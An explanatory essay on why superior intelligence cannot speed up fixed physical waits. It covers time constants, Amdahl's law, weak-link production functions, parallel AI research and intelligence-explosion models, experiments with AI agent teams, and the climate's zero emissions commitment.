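# Problems that superior intelligence cannot speed up because of committed physical processes

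## What makes a process impossible to hurry by thinking?

Many outcomes depend on physical and biological processes that run at their own pace. The deep ocean takes centuries to warm, and a disease such as Alzheimer's develops over many years. A fixed wait is a project step that lasts as long as such a process takes, however much thought or labour people apply to it. If artificial intelligence (AI) systems come to think better and faster than any person, the time spent thinking on a project shrinks towards zero while the fixed waits remain. The project's speed then depends more and more on how many fixed waits it has and how long they last.

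Mathematics involves almost no committed physical processes. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, on the forum LessWrong, djbinder (2026) reported in early December that AI systems, and people who relied heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. One was the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about how the prime numbers are spread and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved it on 20 November with the company's internal Claude models.

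Thinking can speed up mathematics partly because checking a proof doesn't require waiting for a physical process. On a Sunday afternoon in July 2026, an AI model refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a claim in algebra that had been open since 1939, and the verification was complete by the next morning (Fortune, 2026). In October, OpenAI released 372 results together. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that each took about three hours of computing on average, and that 42% came with a complete certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Mistakes also surfaced quickly, and within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen.

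Now suppose the same systems proposed a drug to delay Alzheimer's disease. Checking the proposal would take years instead of one night, because researchers would have to wait to see whether people taking the drug stayed well while similar people without it fell ill.

Even when an idea can be checked quickly, someone or something still has to come up with it. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, examined public records up to August 2026 for changes of pace. The discovery of software flaws had sped up sharply. The encryption library OpenSSL disclosed 39 by early August, compared with 6 in all of 2025. Seven series of algorithmic records, including the strength of a chess engine and the compression of a fixed text, showed no clear acceleration, even though each is scored by a single number. Solving a problem also doesn't change the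 physical world by itself. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results, though he expects mathematics to eventually advance the rest of science and technology.

### Stocks, flows and time constants

A stock is an amount at a given moment, such as the water in a bath. A flow is the rate at which something enters or leaves the stock. A person can decide in an instant to fill the bath and turn the tap in a second, but the level rises only as fast as the water runs in.

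In many systems the outflow grows with the stock. A hot pan loses heat faster than a warm one, and a full bath with the plug out drains faster than a shallow one. The simplest case has a constant inflow F and an outflow equal to the stock x divided by a constant τ (the Greek letter tau). The stock settles where the two flows match, at the equilibrium x_eq = F·τ. Anywhere else it moves towards that equilibrium at a speed proportional to the remaining gap, (x_eq − x)/τ. Solving that equation from a starting value x_0 gives the relaxation formula:

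x(t) = x_eq + (x_0 − x_eq)·exp(−t/τ)

The time constant τ is the time a system takes to close about 63% of the gap to its new equilibrium after a change. Each time constant multiplies the remaining gap by exp(−1), or about 0.37, so 37% of the gap remains after one time constant, 14% after two, and 5% after three. These percentages don't depend on the size of the gap. A pan that loses 63% of its excess heat in half an hour does so whether it started 20 or 60 degrees above room temperature.

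Committed change is change that will still happen because of what people have already done, even if the cause stops now. When a cook takes a joint of beef out of the oven, its centre goes on warming for several minutes because heat keeps moving inwards from the hotter outer layers. Irreversible change is change that nobody can undo on the timescale that matters, whatever they do afterwards. The cooked meat, for example, does not turn raw again when it cools. Committed change need not be irreversible, or even inevitable. The cook can prevent much of the remaining warming by plunging the joint into iced water, but this takes a new and deliberate intervention beyond removing it from the oven.

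### Why a time constant is not always a hard limit

The formula seems to condemn everyone to wait three time constants for 95% of a result. It does so only if the inflow sits at its final setting from the start. Suppose the stock begins at zero and the planner can run the inflow at three times the level needed in the end. The stock then heads for 3·x_eq instead of x_eq:

x(t) = 3·x_eq·(1 − exp(−t/τ))

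The stock reaches the target x_eq when exp(−t/τ) equals 2/3, at t = τ·ln(1.5), or about 0.41τ. The planner then cuts the inflow to its final level, and the stock stays at the target. This takes less than a seventh of the time that the steady setting needs to get 95% of the way. Doctors do the same when they give a large first dose of a drug that the body clears slowly, then smaller doses to hold the level. More generally, an inflow of k times the final level brings the stock to the target after τ·ln(k/(k − 1)), which is 0.69τ for k = 2 and 0.11τ for k = 10.

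The trick works only when there is spare input, and often there is none. The calculation also assumes a single, well-mixed stock. In a thick or layered object, the surface overshoots while the inside lags, so an oven at three times the right temperature chars the outside of a joint of meat long before the middle is warm.

A stock is also harder to lower quickly than to raise. To lower it fast, the planner wants an inflow far below its final level, but the inflow cannot go below zero. Even with the inflow shut off completely, the stock falls as exp(−t/τ) and takes three time constants to lose 95% of itself. Only a second drain would make it fall faster. The same system, with the same τ, can therefore be quick to fill and slow to empty, so whether a wait is physically fixed depends on both the process and the inputs people can control.

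### Four kinds of limit

The formula describes slow relaxation, in which a system drifts towards equilibrium at a speed that depends on its own make-up. In autumn, for example, the walls of a cold stone house take days to warm through even with the heating on full.

Slow accumulation looks similar, but the time it takes is the quantity needed divided by a limited rate of supply. A garden hose that delivers 15 litres a minute fills a 50,000-litre swimming pool in about 56 hours. A pool twice as large takes twice as long, whereas a relaxing system closes 63% of a large gap as quickly as 63% of a small one. A second hose halves the filling time, but some accumulations cannot be sped up by adding another source. An oak adds wood only through its own leaves and roots, so planting a thousand more oaks produces more timber this century but does not produce an old oak any sooner.

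Serial rounds are cycles of trying, waiting and learning, each of which must finish before anyone can design the next. Suppose a gardener wants to find the smallest daily amount of water that keeps a new tomato variety alive through the summer, out of 1,000 possible amounts. With one plant a year and a clear result each time, the gardener can halve the range every summer and needs ten summers. With nine plants a year, the range shrinks to a tenth each time, so the search takes three summers. With 999 plants it takes one summer, which is the minimum however many plants the gardener grows.

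More money and labour therefore allow more trials in each round, but with diminishing returns in how many rounds they save. Thought can instead narrow the range before the first round. A theory of how tomatoes use water that narrowed it to 30 settings before the first planting would cut the ten summers to five, with one plant a year. Superior intelligence helps most in a slow process by getting more out of each round, though it does not shorten the round itself.

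The technology writer Kevin Kelly made this point early, in *Thinkism*, published on The Technium in 2008. He mocked the idea that a machine could cure ageing by reading everything and thinking about it, and argued that experiments on living organisms take calendar time however fast the thinker is. He was right about that, but he didn't account for how many experiments a better thinker might skip.

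Irreversible loss differs from the other cases because waiting does not help. Do the Math's *They Didn't Stand a Chance* (2024) gives the example of a tree that grew for hundreds of years and was cut down in an hour with a chainsaw. If the tree was 300 years old, it took about 2.6 million times as long to grow as to fell. A new tree can grow in its place, but it won't reach the same age within the owner's lifetime. When someone burns the only copy of a letter, nothing is left from which to work out the text. Intelligence can help a great deal in such cases, but only before the act. Faster decisions can even make things worse if they lead people to burn the letter before they think of copying it.

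### Delays that have other causes

Someone adding a room to a house may wait two months for planning permission, then another three for a builder who is free. After the builder pours the foundations, the concrete takes about four weeks to reach its rated strength. Only this last delay comes from a physical process, and even it can be shortened with chemical additives. The other two would disappear if the council met tomorrow and builders were plentiful. One rough test for any delay is whether it would remain if everyone concerned agreed and money and equipment were unlimited.

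Delays caused by permissions, politics, or a shortage of money or machines do not meet this test, although making the machines can involve fixed waits. The United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change makes a similar distinction for adaptation to climate change. Its *Annex II Glossary* (2022) defines a hard limit as one where no action can avoid intolerable risk, and a soft limit as one where options may exist but are not currently available. Institutional delays are soft limits in this sense.

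Even careful writers often mix up these causes. Kelly's essay groups the slow metabolism of a cell with the need for a particle collider, though the first is a biological rate and the second is largely a matter of budget and construction. Duraisamy's *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* does better by separating five sources of delay: deep intelligence, routine labour, experiments and data, infrastructure and capital, and verification together with regulation. He guesses that AI could address perhaps 90% of what holds back pure mathematics and 30% of what holds back commercial aviation. By Amdahl's law, these shares cap the overall gain. The numbers are illustrative, and he says that the categories overlap. Verification and regulation should be separated, because flying a prototype for thousands of hours takes time under any regulator, while the months that paperwork spends in a queue depend on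 how the regulator works.

Institutional delays can still be long and hard to end. A rule can outlast a forest, and a legislature that could change it in an afternoon may never do so. But argument, bargaining or better drafting might remove a rule, and superior intelligence might be good at all of them, whereas none of them can make concrete cure faster.

Unpredictability limits what people can know in advance, but it need not slow anything down. The weather, for example, can depend very sensitively on its starting state, which is why forecasters give probabilities. If small errors in the starting measurements double every two days, then measurements a thousand times more precise extend a useful forecast by only about twenty days, since a thousand is roughly ten doublings. In the real atmosphere the gain is smaller, because errors at the smallest scales grow faster. Better reasoning is subject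 to the same limit. Yet a farmer who cannot know whether it will rain on a given day next month can still dig a ditch just as quickly. Unpredictability causes a wait only when a plan cannot go ahead until the outcome is known.

### What a planner can change

A clever planner facing a slow process has four things to work on, and the joint of beef will do for all of them.

The input is the simplest thing to change. A hotter oven bakes faster, up to the point where the crust burns. This is the overshoot trick, and it is limited by how much spare input there is.

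The physical properties of a system determine how fast a process runs, so speeding it up requires changing the system. Heat takes roughly four times as long to cross twice the thickness, so cutting a joint of meat into slices half as thick reduces the cooking time to about a quarter at the same oven temperature. Living things can also be sped up, but only within narrow limits. Many biochemical reactions run about twice as fast for every 10°C of warming, and seeds sprout sooner in a heated tray, but too much heat kills them. Kelly's claim that nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism is therefore too strong.

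A change of route, or workaround, reaches the same result by a method that avoids the wait. A microwave oven, for example, heats food below its surface, which avoids part of the slow conduction of heat inward. Workarounds are the hardest thing for a forecaster to rule out, because a limit on one method is weak evidence about methods that nobody has tried.

The remaining option is to change the goal. If the guests arrive at eight and the joint will be ready at ten, the host can serve something else, provided the aim was to feed them. *Places to Intervene in a System* (Meadows, 1999) ranks twelve ways to change a system by effectiveness. Changing the goal comes third and changing the length of delays ninth, which roughly fits this example. But the new goal may leave out part of what made the old one worth having, and sometimes the only way to find out is to wait.

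## How much does faster thinking help when some steps must wait?

Suppose a job takes one unit of time. Thinking fills a fraction f of it, and fixed waits fill the rest. If thinking becomes s times faster, its part shrinks to f/s while the waits still take 1 − f, so the whole job goes faster by a factor of

S = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

This formula is Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the argument behind it in 1967, when engineers were debating how much a computer would gain from many processors. Processors can divide some calculations between them, but others must run in order because each uses the result of the one before. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) cites the law as a hard upper bound on what parallel processing can achieve. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same bound to people who work with AI, with the novel part of a task in place of the calculations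 that must run in order.

If a job is 90% thinking and 10% waiting, making the thinking 1,000 times faster cuts the job to 0.1 + 0.0009 of its original time, which makes it about 9.9 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking would make the job only 10 times faster. Most of the gain comes early. Thinking ten times faster makes the job 5.3 times faster, and thinking a hundred times faster makes it 9.2 times faster. At a thousand times, waiting takes up 99% of the job. Duraisamy's guesses about what holds each field back imply a maximum speedup of 10 for pure mathematics and only about 1.4 for commercial aviation.

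The fraction f is a share of calendar time, which can differ a lot from the share of people's effort. Speeding up thought that overlaps with a wait saves no calendar time. A chemist whose reaction takes a week may think hard all week about how to use the product, but the reaction still sets the date of the result.

John Gustafson, another computer scientist, raised a different objection in 1988. People who get a faster machine often keep the running time the same and take on a bigger problem. In the job above, a team could keep its old schedule and put a thousand times as much thought into designing each trial. The team would finish no sooner, but it might learn more. How much more depends on how well the trials were designed to begin with.

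### Rounds and the critical path

Amdahl's law treats a job as a single sequence of steps. In most projects some steps can overlap, so the shortest possible duration is the length of the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps.

Suppose a project has three rounds, and in each one a team spends 3 months designing a trial and then waits 9 months for the result. The project takes 36 months. If the team thinks 100 times faster, each design takes about a day, but the project still takes about 27 months. If the three trials don't depend on one another, the team can design them all at the start and run them side by side, so the waits overlap.

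| | Trials one after another | Trials side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking at the original speed | 36 months | 18 months |
| Thinking 100 times faster | about 27 months | about 9 months |

Running the trials in parallel saves 18 months with no change in thinking speed. That is twice as much as thinking a hundred times faster saves when the trials run one after another. With three independent trials, running them in parallel saves more time than faster thinking does whenever each wait is more than one and a half times as long as the thinking before it.

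Often, though, the design of the second trial depends on the result of the first. The team can still avoid waiting by running at once every version of the later trials that the earlier results might call for. If each trial has two possible results, three rounds take one trial for the first, two for the second and four for the third, or seven in all. With ten possible results per trial, three rounds take 111 trials. With two possible results, ten rounds take 1,023. This approach saves time, but the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

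Whether parallel trials are worth running depends on what each one costs. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, the economist Scherer (2011) used a "dartboard experiment" to work out how many parallel research and development (R&D) attempts a developer should fund when most are worth little and a few are worth a great deal. The best number falls as the cost per attempt rises.

Robotics trials are cheap enough to run in parallel. In *ENPIRE* (2026), several AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) each controlled a physical robot and tested their own idea for training it. The agents started from the same code and copied successful training recipes from one another. The time they needed to find a reliable recipe fell sharply as the number of agents and robots grew. The researchers also measured the share of time that robots spent running experiments. Faster thinking still helps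 when this share is low, because robots stand idle while agents think. Once it is close to 100%, only more robots or fewer experiments would help.

### Weak links

Economists describe a similar limit with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. In a function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), a number σ (sigma) measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which firms shift the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. With thought T and physical work W in equal weights, the function is

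Y = (½·T^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·W^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is 1 or more, enough thought can make up for any shortage of physical work, and unlimited thought gives unlimited output. If σ is below 1, both inputs are essential. Take σ = ½, which turns the exponents into −1 and the function into

Y = 1/(½/T + ½/W)

When T and W both equal 1, output is also 1. With W unchanged, ten times as much thought raises output to 1.82, a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98, and unlimited thought raises it to 2. Physical work is the weak link, the input that limits output however much thought is added. With σ = ½, the function has the same form as Amdahl's law for a job that is half thinking.

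The ceiling depends heavily on σ. In the same example, unlimited thought raises output by only 35% if σ is 0.3, but multiplies it by eight if σ is 0.75. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models research using similar quantities: the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

People who expect a large speed-up sometimes argue by imagining a slowdown. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked ten times slower. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes an imaginary company with a fifth of the usual staff, each working 50 times slower than normal. It argues that anyone who expects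 this company to make much less progress should expect a company with very fast researchers to make correspondingly more.

In the example above, with σ = ½, a tenfold cut in thought divides output by 5.5, while a tenfold increase multiplies it by only 1.8. When an input is essential, losing most of it hurts more than gaining a lot of it helps. The post also discusses possible asymmetries, and its argument still works against the view that thought isn't a constraint at all.

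The example also holds physical work fixed, although people freed from thinking by AI could do some of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) allows for this in a model of AI research, where human researchers concentrate on the remaining tasks as AI takes over others. If unlimited AI took over half the tasks and σ were ½, then under his formula research output would quadruple instead of doubling, because each remaining task would get twice as much human labour. But adding researchers would not shorten a trial that must run for nine months.

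### What automation has done since 1950

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimated how much weak links have mattered to growth in the United States. They treat production as many tasks, each done by people or machines, and measure growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more capital and labour do not explain. Total factor productivity in the private business sector grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023.

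They found that machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Productivity grew mainly because firms kept moving tasks from people to machines. Improvement in people's own performance and all other factors added almost nothing to that growth.

Jones and Tonetti then imagined that firms had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, while the machines already at work kept improving at their historical rate. At least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. As machines improve at a fixed set of tasks, those tasks become cheaper and make up a shrinking share of total cost, so further improvements save less. Capital's share of income in 2023 would have been close to zero instead of 42%. Car manufacturing would have lost 57% of its productivity growth if the freeze had started in 1987, and retail trade and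 software would each have lost 50%.

The 87% depends heavily on two inputs. The first is σ, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.3, partly because the share of income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% to 3% after 2000 while computing power grew rapidly, as a low σ predicts. If σ were 0.1, the lost share would be 57%. If it were 0.5, the loss would exceed all of the growth, so productivity would have fallen. The second input is the pace of automation, which they estimated by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each sector and judge how far each had been automated in each decade. They call this measurement "heroic". If the true pace were half as fast, the estimated advantage of machines over people in the private business sector would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the result would largely disappear.

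In the same model, perfecting a fixed set of tasks gives small gains. Infinite productivity in everything software does today would raise output by about 2% if σ is ½. Infinite productivity in all the cognitive work a person could do remotely, an estimated third of the economy, would raise output by a little under a fifth if σ is 0.3.

The gains are larger when machines keep taking over new tasks. If machines throughout the economy improve at the pace of the private business sector, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend. If they improve at the pace of the computer industry, income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Even this explosion builds slowly, because the last tasks holding back output take decades to automate.

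Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, found much faster growth. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years, and bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough. Both models allow machines to take over the tasks that hold everything else up. A fixed wait is a weak link that is harder to remove, because neither people nor machines perform it. Nobody can automate the months a disease takes to develop, so a project can avoid them only if someone finds a workaround.

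### Trammell's model of parallel research

The calculations so far treat thinking as a single quantity that can grow without limit. But much of the extra thinking will come from running more AI researchers at once, which has its own limits.

Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, contrasts goods with ideas in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). A firm that doubles all its inputs can at least do the same thing twice and get twice as many goods. But if two research teams do the same work, the second copy of the result is worth almost nothing. More researchers speed up progress only if someone can divide the research into different useful tasks, have people or machines do them at the same time, and combine the results.

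The usual growth models do allow for some wasted effort. They write the growth of technology A as

dA/dt = A^(1−β)·E^λ

where E is research effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. λ (lambda) measures how well extra effort pays, and Tadepalli calls it the "stepping-on-toes" parameter. If λ is 0.5, doubling the researchers makes progress only 41% faster. But even then enough researchers can produce any speed at all, and 10,000 times as many would make progress 100 times faster.

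Trammell finds this implausible. He argues that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify improvements, install them and test them, probably through several rounds. A good enough simulator of the production line would let them run some of these tests in parallel.

Such a simulator is an example of what Trammell calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let researchers divide, carry out, coordinate and integrate work. Another example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. In Trammell's model, the effective amount of research is the smaller of the raw supply of research inputs and the amount that parallelization technology can put to use. He thinks the supply of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. Automation could change this by increasing the supply very quickly.

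The stakes are highest in AI research. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI, which makes them better at improving it further. In the usual model, once AI does all the research, effort E grows in proportion to A, and progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. Economists can then estimate the chance of an explosion from historical data. If the model includes parallelization technology, the outcome also depends on how quickly that technology improves.

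| How fast parallelization technology improves | What follows once AI has automated R&D |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs grow | The usual result holds, so progress explodes if the usual condition is met |
| More slowly than research inputs, but faster than the technological frontier | Progress still explodes, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | The growth rate may rise, but it does not keep accelerating |

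Chan and colleagues use historical estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling of software quality makes progress 31% faster, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, AI progress reaches ten times its present pace after about 17 months. If a shortage of parallelization technology cut the gain from each doubling to 14%, the same method gives about 32 months. If the gain fell to zero, software quality would keep doubling every 4.5 months. Historical data on λ and β cannot distinguish these outcomes, because they come from a period when, in Trammell's view, parallelization was seldom the limit.

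The historical estimates are uncertain. Chan and colleagues report ranges for three areas of AI research, and two of the ranges include values too low for an explosion. Tadepalli found an explosion in 49% of his simulations, which use the conventional form of the equation and leave out limits from training runs and experiments.

Trammell gives two reasons why AI research can't run everything at once. First, cognitive work needs coordination, since a million AI researchers are useful only if they make different plans and learn from one another's results. Second, experiments have serial depth, meaning that some computations must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at the same time, but shortening a single experiment requires faster chips or another technical advance.

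A minimum time per round has a large effect on an intelligence explosion. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 19 months. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that truly infinite growth becomes very hard to reach once a model accounts for feedback arriving in separate rounds. If every round lasts at least a week, for example, a hundred rounds take at least a hundred weeks.

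Large training runs for new AI models can now take three months or more. If each doubling of software quality needed its own three-month run, the doubling time could fall from 4.5 months to 3 at best, so progress would become 1.5 times faster rather than ten times. However, one run might bring several doublings. Chan and colleagues also mention that developers can keep improving a model after its main training and that more efficient training would shorten the runs, but they do not know how far either method can go.

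Trammell does not argue that parallelization limits will prevent an explosion. Automated researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results instantly, and he expects a large one-time jump in how many can work together. AI could also speed up research without adding more copies, if each copy became more intelligent, developed better judgement about which experiments to run, or differed more from the others. Copies now tend to share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

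*The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D: Theory and Application to AI*, a paper from July 2026, works out the mathematics of parallel research. Researchers have hardly measured how parallelizable AI research is, so the paper proposes an experiment. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for the same period and measure how much progress each group makes. The paper's example is NanoGPT, a small open-source program for training a language model, which people compete to run as quickly as possible. The results would show the group size beyond which extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way, and how much that size rises with better coordination tools. Fixing the period helps distinguish the slowdown caused by crowding from the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

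The paper suggests another test, based on the history of the NanoGPT contest. If past improvements work independently of one another, different teams could have found them at the same time. If many work only in combination with earlier ones, people probably had to find them in order.

### What teams of agents have managed so far

*Agensh* (2026) comes close to the experiment Trammell proposes. Teams of AI agents had six hours to reproduce pandoc, a document converter. One agent's version passed 33.9% of the tests, 128 agents reached 50.9%, and 1,024 agents reached 55.1%. Each doubling of the team added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and about 1.4 after that. Duplicated work may have caused some of the slowdown, but the last tests may also have been the hardest to pass, and the experiment does not distinguish these effects. Reproducing an existing program also suits a large team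 better than research does, because the program's parts are known in advance.

Results on research-like tasks are more mixed. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel beat a single agent on three of four tasks, including by 21% on a programming-contest puzzle. They gained nothing on a task that involved research on nanochat, another small language model. Progress levelled off even when the agents could communicate. On one task, a team that occasionally cleared its agents' working history ended 15% ahead of parallel agents that kept theirs. Clearing a history takes very little effort, which suggests that there may still be easy ways to improve parallelization.

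Agents can duplicate each other's work even when they share what they know. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a team of agents rewriting the software library libexpat in assembly language. Within 13 minutes, two of them built the same two features, and neither second version improved the best score. In one case, an agent had announced what it was about to do, but the other would have known only if it had re-read the right note.

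*MELD* (2026) gives a simple calculation of how often such duplication leads to failure. Suppose a problem has N possible approaches, only one of them works, and N agents each pick one at random. The probability that they all miss the right one is (1 − 1/N)^N, which is 25% for two agents and about 37% for a hundred. If a coordinator gives each agent a different approach, one of them will always have the right one. Without a coordinator, a problem with 100 approaches needs about 300 agents to bring the chance of failure down to 5%, so in this example good coordination helps as much as tripling the workforce. The calculation assumes that someone can list the possible approaches beforehand, which is often the hard part of research.

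Measurements of very large agent teams are scarce because running the teams takes so much computing power. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) covers more than 8,000 agent runs, but a team of 100 agents on one of its tasks needed 140 high-end processors at once for 12 hours. The researchers therefore tested their largest teams on only four tasks, mostly twice each.

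### What a fixed share leaves out

Amdahl's law takes f as given, which assumes that a better thinker goes through the same steps and only finishes some of them sooner. But a better thinker might find that some steps are unnecessary. Duraisamy acknowledges that this limitation applies to his own figures, and says that the shares could change once intelligence crosses some threshold.

Mathematicians have already removed some of the waiting in their field, since a computer can check a proof written in Lean without human experts.

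The formula is easy to extend. Let c be the share of the waiting that better thinking removes, by simulation or by some other workaround. Then

S = 1/((1 − f)(1 − c) + f/s)

If thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, the job that is 90% thinking speeds up 9.9 times. Also removing half of the waiting raises the speed-up to about 20 times, and removing 90% of it raises the speed-up to about 92. In the three-round project, a team that thinks 100 times faster but still needs three rounds takes 27 months, while a team that thinks no faster than before but designs one trial good enough to replace all three takes 12.

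Waiting can also take up a larger share of the total time if AI systems propose drugs or materials faster than laboratories can test them, because the proposals form a queue. More laboratories would shorten the queue but wouldn't make each test faster.

A forecaster can estimate f from records of past projects. Those records are a poor guide to c, because the people who ran the projects usually left out every wait they knew how to avoid.

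## If emissions stopped today, what would the climate still do?

If people stopped emitting carbon dioxide (CO2) today, Earth's average surface temperature would probably stay close to its present level for at least fifty years, but the sea would keep rising for thousands of years. The two differ because parts of the climate respond at different speeds, and these speeds determine how much of the outcome better technology could still change.

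CO2 slows the escape of heat to space, so the Earth now takes in more energy than it gives off. About 91% of the extra heat since 1971 has gone into the ocean, according to the review *The Zero Emissions Commitment and climate stabilization* (2023). The deep water is still cold and draws heat down from the surface, which keeps the surface cooler than it would eventually become if the air's composition stayed as it is now.

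After emissions stop, the deep ocean keeps warming towards equilibrium with a time constant of centuries, as in the relaxation formula. As it warms, it draws less heat from above, so the surface warms too. Meanwhile, plants, soils and seawater, which now absorb roughly half of each year's emissions, keep removing CO2 because the air still holds more than they are in balance with. The concentration falls, so the air traps less heat and the surface cools. The zero emissions commitment, the change in global temperature after CO2 emissions stop, is the sum of this warming and cooling.

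### Constant concentration is not zero emissions

Past emissions have not locked in decades of further surface warming, although many people believe they have. The belief comes from a different thought experiment, in which the concentration of CO2 stays constant. The deep ocean then keeps warming and nothing offsets it. To hold the concentration constant, people would have to keep emitting, at first about half as much as now, to replace what land and sea absorb. Phrases such as "warming in the pipeline" cover both cases, which is one reason people confuse them.

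It is uncertain how much the world would warm if the atmosphere's composition stayed as it is today. *Considerations of Earth climate sensitivity based on peculiarities of planetary heat capacity* (2025) quotes an estimate that total warming would eventually reach 1.31°C above pre-industrial levels, or more than 2°C after a correction for the "pattern effect". The correction is made because the oceans have warmed in recent decades in a geographical pattern that helps the Earth shed heat, and this pattern may not last. The world has already warmed by about 1.3°C, so the corrected figure implies at least 0.7°C more.

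Sanderson, Sandstad and colleagues separately calculated the warming and the cooling that would follow zero emissions in *Decomposition of the Zero Emissions Commitment into thermal warming pipeline*, posted in May 2026. To do this, they fitted a simple model of heat and carbon to the output of ten Earth system models, which are large computer simulations of the atmosphere, ocean, land and carbon cycle.

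| Average of ten models | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Warming from the ocean catching up | +0.22°C | +0.34°C |
| Cooling from carbon uptake | −0.23°C | −0.36°C |
| Net change | −0.01°C | −0.02°C |

They also derived an approximate formula for the warming part:

warming after Δt years ≈ T_0·(1/r − 1)·Δt/τ

Suppose the warming when emissions stop, T_0, is 1.8°C, the share of the eventual warming that has already appeared at the surface, r, is 0.6, and the slow time constant of the ocean, τ, is 300 years. The eventual warming at constant concentration would be 1.8/0.6 = 3°C, so 1.2°C has yet to appear. About a sixth of that, or 0.2°C, would appear in the first 50 years. This delay helps people because it gives land and sea time to absorb carbon before most of the remaining warming arrives.

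This also explains why the dispute over hidden warming matters less than it seems. According to Sanderson and colleagues, lowering r by a tenth raises the warming still to come at constant concentration by about 0.5°C, but raises the zero emissions commitment after 50 years by only about 0.05°C.

### How firm is the near-zero average?

The models varied widely around the average. In the fits, the net change after 50 years ranged from −0.19°C to +0.33°C, and eight of the ten models cooled slightly. After a century, the range was −0.30°C to +0.58°C. The remaining ocean warming varied about twice as much between models as the cooling from carbon uptake, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so they cancel on average but not in every model.

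Nobody knows whether the cancellation is partly a coincidence. The same currents carry heat and carbon into the deep ocean, which would link the rates of heat and carbon uptake. But plants and soils take up much of the carbon instead, and the weak correlation is evidence against a close link.

During the public review of *Decomposition of the Zero Emissions Commitment into thermal warming pipeline*, Sanderson reported in August that he had widened one of the simple model's assumed ranges and refitted everything. The thermal and carbon parts still nearly cancelled, but the simple model's estimate for any single Earth system model was typically off by about 0.10°C, almost as much as the Earth system models differ from one another. He also warned that the carbon part may vary more in a warmer world than these experiments suggest.

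Other estimates are similar. In *A normalised framework for the Zero Emissions Commitment*, Williams, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) examined nine models under an older experimental design. Fifty years after emissions stopped, the temperature change averaged −0.11°C and ranged from −0.3°C to +0.28°C. In 2021, the IPCC judged that if emissions stopped after about 2°C of warming, the change after 50 years would probably be smaller than 0.3°C in either direction. It did not assess longer periods. In some simulations that run for several centuries, the surface cools for about a hundred years and then starts to warm again.

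These figures cover only CO2. People also emit methane, which warms the planet and breaks down within about a decade, and sulphur particles, which cool it and fall out of the air within weeks. The two effects now roughly cancel. If all emissions stopped at once, the particles would disappear first, so the temperature would rise for a while, then fall as the methane broke down. *Considerations of Earth climate sensitivity* quotes an estimate that if all emissions had stopped in 2020, there would still have been a 15% chance of passing 1.5°C and a 1–2% chance of passing 2°C.

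Regional climates can keep changing even when the global average is stable. *Exploring climate stabilisation at different global warming levels in ACCESS-ESM-1.5* found significant regional changes for centuries after emissions stopped, with sea ice following different paths in the Arctic and the Antarctic. *Detectability of Post‐Net Zero Climate Changes and the Effects of Delay* (King, 2025) found that five more years of high emissions made a detectable difference to later temperatures over most of the planet.

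### The flat10MIP experiment

The ten models all ran the same experiment, *flat10MIP*, which Sanderson, Brovkin and colleagues (2025) designed to make such comparisons cleaner. Emissions stay at 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year, close to the present rate, for 100 years, which adds up to 1,000 billion tonnes. (A tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of CO2.) In one branch of the experiment, emissions then drop to zero immediately. In another, they fall steadily, reach zero in year 150 and turn negative, until by year 300 people have removed as much carbon as they emitted.

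In earlier experiments, modellers raised the CO2 concentration by 1% a year, then calculated the emissions each model would have needed. Each model had a different emissions path, and most ended at 16 to 22 billion tonnes a year. Stopping from such a high rate exaggerates the warming or cooling that follows, because the ocean and land are further from balance. When emissions were instead held constant before stopping, the zero emissions commitment after 50 years was on average 30% smaller in size, whether positive or negative.

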